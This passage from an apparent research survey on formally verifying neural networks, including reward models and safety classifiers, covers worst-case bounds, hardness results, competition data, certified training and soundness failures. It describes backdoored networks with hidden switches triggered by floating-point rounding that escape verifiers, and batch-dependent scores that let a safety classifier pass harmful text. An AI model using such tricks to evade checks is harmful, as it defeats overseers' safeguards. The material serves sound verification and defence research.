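The problem becomes easy when the query is fixed. The output exceeds a level λ exactly when the sum of e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) over all tokens is positive, where hⱼ is token j's contribution to the score being maximized. With the query fixed, each term depends on only one token, so the solver can maximize the terms separately, add the results, and adjust λ until the total is zero. That λ is the exact worst case, and the tokens chosen form an input that reaches it.

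The same method works when each position has a list of permitted words. Suppose the first position can hold word A, with e^s = 1 and h = 4, or word B, with e^s = 3 and h = 2. The second position can hold C, with e^s = 1 and h = 0, or D, with e^s = 3 and h = 1. At λ = 2, the terms are 2 for A, 0 for B, −2 for C and −3 for D. The largest terms for the two positions, from A and C, add up to zero, so the maximum output is 2. Checking all four combinations confirms this.

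If the query word can also vary, the solver repeats the calculation for each possible query word. For the earlier 20-word sentence with nine options per word, it computes about 1,500 scores instead of checking 1.2 × 10¹⁹ sentences, and the answer is exact. A list is therefore easier to search than a box in this case.

For the remaining case, where queries vary over continuous regions, Ataei constructs a relaxation related to the semidefinite ones described earlier. Its unknowns include the product of each token's attention weight and the change in that token's vector, which preserves the link between scores and values that the 0.73 bound lost. On an example of that kind, it returned the exact worst case. In general, its error shrinks with the square of the permitted change, so halving the change cuts the error to about a quarter.

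Ataei tested the relaxation on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five short prompts. The table gives the median amount by which each bound exceeded the worst case, as a share of the range over which the output could move. The permitted change is expressed as a percentage of the length of each token's vector.

| Query | Permitted change | CROWN | Ataei's relaxation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
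| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

CROWN's excess was typically 4 to 20 times that of Ataei's bound, which was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons. The excess is measured against the exact worst case when the query is fixed, but against the worst input found by a search when the query varies, so the true errors in the varying case could be slightly smaller. Ataei's bound takes longer to compute, with a median of 10 seconds per case for a fixed query and 22 for a varying one, compared with about 0.02 seconds or less for CROWN.

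### From one head to a whole model

These results do not yet extend to a complete transformer. The exact method for word lists requires each token's vector to depend on only one word. That is true in the first layer, but from the second layer on, attention can make the vector at one position depend on every word that position has attended to. The list of possible vectors may then be as long as the list of possible sentences.

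The fixed-query result has the same limit. A reward model usually computes its score at the final token. If that token is always the same end marker, its query in the first layer is fixed, but its query in the second layer already depends on the rest of the text.

Each layer of GPT-2 small also adds the outputs of 12 attention heads, and the input that is worst for one head may be harmless for another. Adding the 12 separate worst cases gives a valid bound, but possibly one that no text comes close to. The combined output of the heads then passes through layer normalization and a feed-forward network before the next layer repeats the process.

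Ataei measured how quickly the errors of a straight-line approximation build up within one of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. CROWN bounds each operation separately and adds up the worst cases. The theory predicts that this sum will be too high by a median factor of 140. For changes of up to 0.1%, CROWN's actual bound was even looser, at 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum.

The permitted changes to the normalized vectors that a head reads are also very small. Swapping one word for another usually moves its vector much further. Even at 1%, most cases fall in the range where Ataei found every method loose on artificial heads.

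## How large a network can be verified exactly, and what stops it?

Even without attention, checking a network is hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in the class. The counterexample problem is in NP because one linear program can finish the check once the on-off state of every ReLU is known.

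### A logic puzzle inside a network

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, it is enough to turn an arbitrary 3-SAT puzzle into a network. Such a puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network has two outputs:

- **y₁ checks the clauses.** For the clause above, ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) is 1 if all three parts are false and 0 otherwise. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so y₁ ≥ 1 only if every clause is true.
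- **y₂ checks the variables.** A solver may also choose fractions, and setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy any puzzle. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output y₂ adds up these expressions, so y₂ ≤ 0 only if no variable is a fraction.

So an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For a puzzle with v variables and c clauses, the network needs one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs.

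Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables each. There are about 10³⁰ possible assignments of 100 variables, yet four tools answered all 100 questions correctly within a limit of about 100 seconds per question.

The theorem does not contradict that result. It means that, unless P = NP, every exact method needs more than polynomial time on some family of networks as they grow. It does not give a running time for a particular trained network and specification. A trained network may be much easier to verify than the worst case, because training isn't designed to encode hard puzzles, but nothing guarantees this.

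### Transformers that read text of any length

For transformers, the difficulty also depends on how long the text may be. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text makes a given transformer encoder output 1. Its results also apply to whether any text makes the score reach a threshold.

| Encoder | Text length | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardmax attention, ReLU networks inside the attention scores and after attention, and position vectors that contain each position's number and the sum of all numbers up to it | Any | Undecidable |
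| The same, with precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length | Any | Undecidable |
| Any encoder that a computer can run in polynomial time | At most n tokens | Decidable |
| Softmax or hardmax, a fixed number of bits per number, and position vectors that repeat periodically | Any | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| A fixed number of bits per number and arbitrary position vectors | Any | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

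Hardmax gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among ties. "Undecidable" means no program can answer correctly for every encoder of that type, however long it runs. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a "yes" answer may take exponential time. Its hardest problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, even if P = NP.

The difficulty of the third case depends on how n is written. If the class includes the encoders in the first row, the problem is NP-complete when n is written in unary, as a row of n marks, and NEXPTIME-complete when n is written in binary, because a few digits can allow a very long text.

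A deployed reward model has a maximum text length and stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, so its worst case is decidable. In principle, a computer could score every text, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the number of texts has about 42,000 digits. The hardness results may not carry over directly, because the encoders that Sälzer and colleagues study let each position attend to later ones, and most language models do not.

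### Sizes and solve rates in the competition

Worst-case theory does not establish how well current tools perform on trained networks. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN from Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and from Ladner and colleagues for July 2026. The tool won in both years. A question counts as solved if the tool found a proof or a counterexample within the time limit.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved, 2025 | Solved, 2026 |
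| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with on-off activations | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| Residual networks, 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Residual network, 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
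| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

Tools can now verify the aircraft networks much faster. Reluplex took about 110 hours on one property in 2017, and in 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

The questions changed somewhat between the two years, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The vision-transformer and residual-network benchmarks also exclude questions that simple bound propagation could already prove, which makes their rates lower than they would be for randomly chosen images. For the traffic-sign classifiers, every solved question had a counterexample, and no tool proved a property in either year.

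In 2026, one tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions. A better method may explain this result, but ACT solved only 24.5% of the questions about the first group of residual networks, where α,β-CROWN solved 80%. The benchmark excludes images for which an attack had found a counterexample, so it is a poor test for false proofs.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool combined an attack with bound propagation but never split a problem into cases. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, so splitting and the other refinements accounted for most of α,β-CROWN's proofs.

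These networks are small compared with language models, and checking the code that runs them, including its rounding errors, is even harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 problems for such checks, on networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

### Why parameter count misleads

A solver reached 100% on a network with 138 million parameters and about 62% on networks with fewer than 77,000. Each parameter adds arithmetic, but the cases a solver must consider come from unstable neurons. The number of free inputs limits how many combinations of these cases are possible.

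In the first layer, each ReLU switches along a flat boundary through the input space. With d free inputs, k such boundaries divide the space into at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from k. An aircraft network has 50 ReLUs per layer and five inputs, so its first layer has at most about 2.4 million on-off combinations, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, if every combination could occur. For a lattice network with two inputs, even 1,000 ReLUs in the first layer would allow only about 500,000. If a token's 4,000-coordinate embedding is free, this formula rules out nothing until the layer has more than 4,000 ReLUs.

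The 18 questions about VGG-16 cover changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Each ReLU in the first layer takes its input from a three-by-three patch of pixels, so changing one pixel affects only 576 of that layer's roughly 3.2 million ReLUs, and the rest stay constant. The size of each change also matters. α,β-CROWN solved 99% of the questions about room-recognition networks with up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs, but some of those questions concern camera movements of a hundredth of a millimeter.

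The most direct evidence about unstable neurons comes from ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones, without changing the function the network computes. For example, if a neuron is always on, its output equals its input h, which also equals ReLU(h − t) − ReLU(t − h) + t for any constant t. Two ReLUs can therefore replace the neuron, and both are unstable if t lies within the range of h.

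The vision transformers have softmax attention as well as thousands of free inputs, and a language model has both on a much larger scale.

### An estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model

By parameter count, an 8-billion-parameter reward model is only about 58 times as large as VGG-16. Counting the steps that a solver has to relax gives a very different comparison. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

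- The model has 32 layers, vectors with 4,096 coordinates, and 32 attention heads per layer with 128 coordinates each.
- Each feed-forward part has 14,336 units per position. Each unit multiplies a curved activation by a second number, as in many current models.
- The text has 480 fixed tokens, 20 free ones and a fixed end marker, where the head computes the score.

Attention in such a model reads only earlier tokens, so the first 480 positions are constants in every layer, and 21 positions vary.

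| Step that needs a relaxation | Per layer | All 32 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponentials in the softmax | 330,000 | 10.6 million |
| Products of two varying numbers in attention | 1.9 million | 60.6 million |
| Curved activations in the feed-forward part | 301,000 | 9.6 million |
| Products in the feed-forward part | 301,000 | 9.6 million |
| Coordinates rescaled by normalization | 172,000 | 5.5 million |

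The larger of the competition's vision transformers divides an image into 16 patches and has three layers with three heads each, which gives it roughly 2,500 attention weights. Each weight takes one exponential to compute, and the language model has more than 4,000 times as many exponentials. A safety classifier built on the same backbone would have the same counts.

Suppose the 9.6 million curved activations were ReLUs and nothing else in the network made verification harder. In the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested with small boxes, about 0.65% of the ReLUs were unstable. The same share here would leave about 63,000 unstable neurons, while classifiers with 300 to 550 took minutes per image. The share here would probably be much higher, because replacing 20 tokens changes the input far more than faint noise does.

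A faster solver can't make up for this. One pass of bound propagation over 21 positions takes at least 3 × 10¹¹ operations, at two operations per parameter and position. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could bound about 10¹¹ cases in a year, which is enough to try every combination of states for 36 neurons. A thousand chips would raise that to 46 neurons.

Branch-and-bound could avoid most of these combinations if its early bounds were tight, but with 32 layers they probably wouldn't be. When Shi and colleagues went from two layers to three, the change their method could tolerate fell by half. If it kept halving with each layer, it would be about half a billion times smaller at 32 layers than at three. Large models may not follow that pattern, and newer bounds are tighter, but they would need to be enormously tighter to make up that difference.

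Plain enumeration does better when very few tokens are free. On the same chip at full efficiency, scoring all 16 billion two-token suffixes would take about nine days. Scoring all three-token suffixes would take more than 4,000 years.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

The estimate assumes a network that was not trained to be easy to verify. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a training method that makes verification easier. For each training example, the developer defines a box of nearby inputs, propagates it through the network with interval arithmetic, and adds a penalty based on the worst score the resulting bounds allow. If a layer computes Wx + b, and the box has center m and half-widths r, the new box has center Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. IBP roughly doubles training time.

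The penalty favors weights that keep the boxes small and neurons that stay either on or off throughout each box. These constraints make it harder to fit the data. The film-review classifier that Jia and colleagues trained this way lost accuracy on unaltered reviews.

Newer methods try to reduce the loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, combines the interval penalty, which overestimates the worst case, with a penalty from an attack, which underestimates it. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way, four of which appear below. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

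| Images and largest change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Correct throughout the box, with proof | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, so even the smaller change lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points or more. Widening the network recovered a little accuracy but more than doubled the timeouts. The extra timeouts could explain the whole drop in the share proved robust, so the wide network may be no less robust.

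*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) compared IBP with adversarial training, which trains on inputs found by an attack, using networks with about 191,000 parameters. On handwritten digits, it verified up to 78% of samples after IBP and 65% after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, IBP did no better than ordinary training. With input changes of 0.006, about 1% of samples were verified after IBP, compared with 67% after adversarial training.

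IBP itself may not have caused the difference. On CIFAR-10, the changes used in adversarial training were four times as large as those used in IBP. The digit results are also odd, because the share verified after IBP rises from 18% to 78% as the permitted change grows from 0.01 to 0.08. That is impossible for a fixed network and set of images, since the larger box contains the smaller one, and random sampling is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

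Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that IBP failed on CIFAR-10 because its images have 3,072 inputs instead of 784, and note that the photographs are also more complex. The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation, because α,β-CROWN proved 66% of images correct at 2/255 (about 0.008) for MTL-IBP networks with the same 3,072 inputs. The *Veriphi* result is better evidence that the details of certified training matter than that such training can't work on color photographs.

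For text, the choice of box is a further obstacle. IBP tightens the bounds for the boxes used in training, such as those around listed synonyms. A box that covers every possible token at 20 positions spans the whole embedding table, and it contains both harmful and harmless texts, which should receive different scores. Training cannot narrow the range of scores for such a box without leaving the reward model or classifier unable to separate those texts.

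## Do exact verifiers find failures that attacks miss, and when are they wrong?

Exact solvers cannot handle a large reward model, but researchers can run a solver and an attack on the same problem for a small network and compare the results. Counterexamples that only the solver finds are evidence of how much the attack misses, while any counterexample to a property the solver reported as proved means that the solver is wrong.

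### Attacks compared with the true minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to measure how close an attack comes to the best possible one. The attack looks for the smallest change to an image of a handwritten digit that makes a classifier label it as a chosen wrong digit. It follows the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes have the most effect. The size of the change it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum, and repeated Reluplex checks of smaller changes locate that minimum to within 0.001.

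The classifier had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Ten images, each with nine wrong digits as targets, were tested on two networks with two measures of distance. That made 360 searches for the smallest change that would produce the wrong digit, and Reluplex finished 189 of them. When distance meant the largest change to any pixel, the attack came within about 12% of the true minimum on average. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller, because the attack had stopped at a change that no small adjustment could improve. Random starting steps helped little, but the attack reached the exact solution when it started slightly closer to it.

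One of the two networks had gone through adversarial training. Across the 35 pairs of image and label that Reluplex finished for both networks, this training raised the average smallest change needed to fool the network from 0.039 to 0.165. Testing with one attack could have shown only that this attack now needed larger changes, while the exact minimums show that no attack can succeed with a smaller change on those images and labels. In 7 of the 35 cases, the training lowered the minimum, by about 13% on average.

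Tjeng and colleagues fixed the size of the change and counted the images for which their mixed-integer program found a counterexample but a gradient attack did not. The table gives these counts per 10,000 test images for four classifiers of digit images, which share a design but were each trained for a different size of change. The last column leaves out images that the classifier gets wrong without any change.

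| Largest change per pixel | Wrong without any change | Wrong after the attack | Wrong for some change (exact) | Breakable images that the attack missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 189 | 411 | 438 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 423 | 954 | 1,068 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 1,140 | 2,270 | 2,579 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 2,613 | 3,922 | 4,898 | 43% |

The program also broke every image that the attack broke. The attack was far more likely to miss an image when the image's nearest counterexample lay close to the edge of the permitted box, in which case only a small part of the box gives a wrong answer.

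### An attack built from a verifier

Mixed-integer solvers are slow at attacking networks, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the search for speed in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022). Verifiers usually split the case with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree of cases. This suits a proof, which must cover every case, but counterexamples appear only deep in the tree, where most neurons have a fixed on-off state.

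BaB-Attack moves quickly down the search tree by splitting on several neurons at once. It bounds all the resulting cases on a GPU and keeps a random selection weighted toward the most promising. An attack succeeds when the score f falls below zero. The search keeps a case whose lower bound on f is L with a probability proportional to e^(−0.1L), so it is about 1.5 times as likely to keep a case with a bound of −5 as one with a bound of −1. It drops cases with a positive lower bound. A mixed-integer solver then works on the remaining cases, which are much smaller problems because many neurons are already fixed.

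BaB-Attack also uses near misses from fast gradient attacks. If many near misses share the same neuron states, the search fixes those states and considers only inputs that have them. A parallel search takes one near miss, frees some of its neurons and lets the solver set their states. The tree search could backtrack until it had covered every case, but this would usually take too long, so BaB-Attack is incomplete in practice.

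Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on questions that other methods had left open. In a talk on the work, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang defines these as questions that no verifier could prove and for which neither AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, nor a gradient attack with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps found a counterexample. BaB-Attack found counterexamples to some of them and was about ten times faster than a mixed-integer solver. The results show that strong attacks miss some counterexamples, but not how often this happens on ordinary questions, because only hard ones were tested.

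### Has the advantage shrunk?

The 2026 competition gives a rough answer. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, runs an attack and bound propagation but never splits a problem, so it stands in here for attack alone. The counts below, from Ladner and colleagues, show how many counterexamples were found by SuperSimple and by the winner, α,β-CROWN, which includes BaB-Attack.

| Networks | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
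| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual networks, 100 kinds of object | 33 | 33 |
| Residual network, 200 kinds of object | 35 | 38 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA benchmark) | 126 | 127 |
| Image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP | 11 | 11 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 |
| Logic puzzles encoded as networks | 34 | 50 |

On the image classifiers, SuperSimple found 205 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 209. That advantage is much smaller than the 11% to 43% that Tjeng and colleagues measured, although the networks differ, and some of the properties α,β-CROWN left unsolved may have counterexamples that neither tool found. For these networks, exact search is now mainly useful for its proofs. On the first group of residual networks, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none.

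Exact verifiers have a larger advantage over attacks on the aircraft networks and logic puzzles than on images, because the input sets are wide or the solution requires a particular combination of yes-or-no choices. Searching over tokens also involves discrete choices, so attacks may miss more failures on text than they do on images.

A certificate from an incomplete verifier can sometimes settle whether an attack missed a failure, without exact search. In a test that *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes, a gradient attack succeeded on 12% of inputs for one classifier and 10% for another, while incomplete verifiers left at most 12% unproved, so at most about 2% of inputs remained undecided. Better attacks alone cannot rule out missed failures. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluates networks with ensembles of attacks that look for the smallest harmful change, but each distance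 they return is only an upper limit on the size of that change.

### Counterexamples planted on purpose

When one tool reports a proof that no other tool can confirm or refute, there is usually no way to know whether it is right. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks with known counterexamples hidden in them. They chose a random point near the edge of each input box and trained the network to give a wrong answer there by a small margin, while training it to answer correctly at every point an attack found. Training on new attack points kept undoing earlier progress, so they trained on the points from the latest 300 rounds together.

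Researchers planted 260 counterexamples in 26 small networks that each had 10 to 75 inputs. They then ran AutoAttack and a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and kept the 206 counterexamples that neither attack had found. These were extremely close to correctly classified points. In one network, whose input boxes extended 0.5 in each direction, the average distance was 0.00026.

The verifiers rarely found the planted counterexamples either. With 100 seconds per question, no tool found more than a quarter of them on any network design except one, where the best result was 65%. By 2026 the tools had improved. On a competition version with 60 questions, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, while SuperSimple found none. Huan Zhang, who co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, also co-wrote *SoundnessBench*, but Vibecheck comes from a different group. This is the clearest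 case of systematic search finding what attacks miss, on networks designed to defeat attacks.

### False proofs

The benchmark was built mainly to catch verifiers that report a proof where a counterexample exists, and it caught three. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on neurons, both reported proofs for all ten questions with planted counterexamples in two networks that use average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of its input with their averages. Both tools computed bounds with the same software library, which failed to handle overlapping patches and gave wrong bounds for them without warning. Because the tools shared this error, their agreement was no evidence that either was right. The library's developers fixed it after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases.

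The third tool, the 2023 version of Marabou, reported proofs that no counterexample existed in 19 of 20 cases where one had been planted in vision transformers, and in all ten such cases for another network. Its developers suspect a problem in how it used Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the exact cause remains unknown. In that year's competition, Marabou had also reported proofs for every question about a set of vision transformers, which were later found to be unsound. ACT had a perfect score on that vision transformer benchmark in 2026 but did not enter the SoundnessBench part of the competition, so its proofs are worth checking independently.

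The competition's own error counts are harder to interpret. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice. The first scoring required a counterexample to violate the property exactly on the organizers' machine, and the second allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

| Tool | 2025, strict rule | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
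| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

These figures include both false answers and claims of a counterexample that came without a valid one, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate, an early prototype that first entered in 2026, had 955 such results.

A tolerance raises the counts because it makes more counterexamples valid, and each one can overturn another tool's proof. Suppose one tool reports a proof that a score never exceeds 10, and another submits an input that scores 10.0000003 on its own machine but 9.9999998 on the organizers'. The counterexample is invalid under the strict rule but valid with the tolerance, so the proof then counts as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues found real counterexamples that held on one type of hardware but not on another.

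For 2026, the organizers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input set. If a counterexample's output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Under these rules, α,β-CROWN made only one recorded error. The true number could be higher, because for most questions the organizers can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample.

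### Why a proof may not hold for the running network

Even a bug-free verifier usually proves something about a network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit floating point, both give 1.

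In 2021, Jia and Rinard attacked verified networks by exploiting a difference in precision between the verifier and the running network. The same year, Zombori and colleagues built a network to exploit rounding errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. Verifiers that use only bound propagation can avoid the second problem by rounding every bound outward. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that this still doesn't protect a deployed network, because the bounds describe the network computed in real-number arithmetic.

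The paper demonstrates this with a digit classifier that contains a hidden switch. One neuron computes a sum like the one above, and the result determines whether the network answers normally or gives wrong answers. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier configurations tested, including several of β-CROWN, missed this switch based on precision and the hardest of three switches based on the order of addition. That last switch never changed the network's behavior in the eight computing environments tested, although a different order of addition would trigger it.

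Rounding has much smaller effects in ordinary networks than in these sabotaged ones. A developer who trained the network can reasonably expect a proof with a comfortable margin to hold despite rounding, but has less reason for confidence if the network was downloaded from a stranger. Proving that rounding can never eliminate the margin is difficult because it requires finding the worst order of addition, which *No Soundness in the Real World* conjectures to be NP-hard.

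Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, causes a larger change. If a reward head reads 4,096 coordinates between −1 and 1, and quantization shifts each weight by up to 0.001, the score can move by as much as 4.1. A proof with a margin of 0.5 for the original weights would not cover the quantized model. The verifier has to use the quantized weights or bound the difference between the two models. If a quantized network runs entirely in fixed-point arithmetic, where numbers have a set number of decimal or binary places, its rounding errors have known limits, which helps verification.

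### Batching adds variation to language models

A language-model server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch. GPU software may divide long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same text can get a slightly different score depending on how many other requests arrive at the same time. In an extreme case, one of the sabotaged digit classifiers was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate with batches of ten, on the same GPU with the same software.

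Language models also often store intermediate results in bfloat16, a 16-bit format so coarse that 256 + 1 rounds to 256. The hardware typically adds long sums at higher precision but rounds the results before the next step. A safety classifier with a threshold of 0.8 might block a harmful text in one batch and pass it in another if the text scores almost exactly 0.8.

Software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size would remove this source of variation, but it usually runs slower. A verifier could then follow the same order, precision and rounding rules, and *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval bounds computed this way contain the deployed network's output. A tester can check a counterexample without such a proof by running it on the deployed system at several batch sizes.

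### Proofs that another program can check

A mature verifier is too large and complex to verify directly, so researchers have had verifiers produce proofs that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual format, a tree that copies the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers for the constraints in that case. The checker multiplies the constraints by these, adds them up and confirms that the result is impossible.

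The earlier proof that the toy reward head's score f = 2z₁ + z₂ never exceeds 2.2 has two cases, so it needs two such lists. With neuron 2 off, the multipliers are 2 for the triangle constraint on z₁ and 1 each for x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0. With neuron 2 on, they are 2 for the triangle constraint and 2 for x₁ ≤ 1. After the checker substitutes each case's formula for z₂, both sums give f ≤ 2, which contradicts f > 2.2. The checker also confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and that the limits used to build the triangle constraint are correct. None of these checks depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

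The main drawback is size, because every final case needs its own list. The drone-controller proof with complete clipping involved examining 1.1 billion cases. If each split made two cases, about 550 million of them were final, and at 1,000 four-byte numbers per list, the proof would fill about 2.2 terabytes. Producing the lists also takes extra computation during the search. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reduces this work by first looking for a smaller, simplified network on which the property still holds. Any verifier can be used for this step, and the method attempts a proof only after the verifier returns UNSAT. The final proof must also show that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

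The checker must also be trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's proof checker is part of Marabou, and recommends writing checkers in languages that allow them to be formally proved correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first certified checker of this kind. Proof production started with Marabou and is still far from standard. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

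A proof checker can catch an error in the search, but it may miss one in the translation from the network file to constraints. It would catch a mistake like the average-pooling error only if it independently derived the correct constraints for that layer. Even a proof that passes every check describes the network in exact arithmetic, unless its constraints include the rounding of the deployed system.

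## What has exact search shown about reward models?

Enumeration avoids most of the problems that make a verifier's proof hard to trust. It runs the network on every input in the set, so nobody has to translate the network into constraints, and the scores already include rounding effects. It also appears to be the only exact method anyone has used on a reward model, since no published study seems to have used mixed-integer programming, SMT solving or bound propagation.

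### Every one-token answer

Christian and colleagues used exhaustive token search with their question about "the greatest thing ever", which asks for a one-word answer. They tested ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Six started from Llama 3 models and four from Gemma 2. Scoring every token in their vocabularies requires about 1.8 million scores per prompt across the ten models. The search produces a complete ranking of tokens for each model, whereas a solver returns a single worst input.

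The rankings differed sharply, even for two models from the same developer. The smallest Gemma-based model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", and its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. A Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had more influence on the first model and training for helpfulness had more influence on the second.

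They also scored about 7,500 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website whose visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The average correlation between a model and the website's visitors was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The visitors are not a representative sample and they saw pictures, so a model whose ranking differs from theirs isn't necessarily wrong. But because the models' rankings differ so much from each other, a worst-case result for one model may be weak evidence about another with a similar benchmark rank.

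Changing "greatest" to "worst" in the prompt did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored low on both prompts, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. On the "greatest" prompt, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. On the "worst" prompt, this pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues worry that asking annotators only which response is better leaves reward models poor at telling bad responses apart.

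Common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This held in all ten models for the "best" prompt, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of the effect. After an adjustment for sentiment, the effect was clearest for "worst", where it held in eight models, compared with five for "greatest" and two for "best".

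The most troubling results concern identity groups. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model, "homosexuals" scored −11.31 as an answer to the "greatest" prompt, below "raping" at −10.68. The website's visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th of the 7,500 items, but the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the responses that annotators reject, but the models' developers documented their training data too poorly to confirm this. Exact search can also verify whether a model has a given property, such as never scoring a neutral name for a group below a word for a violent crime. The scores for "homosexuals" and "raping" are a counterexample for the Llama-based model, and the full list of scores would prove the property for a model that had no counterexample.

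### Following a bias through training

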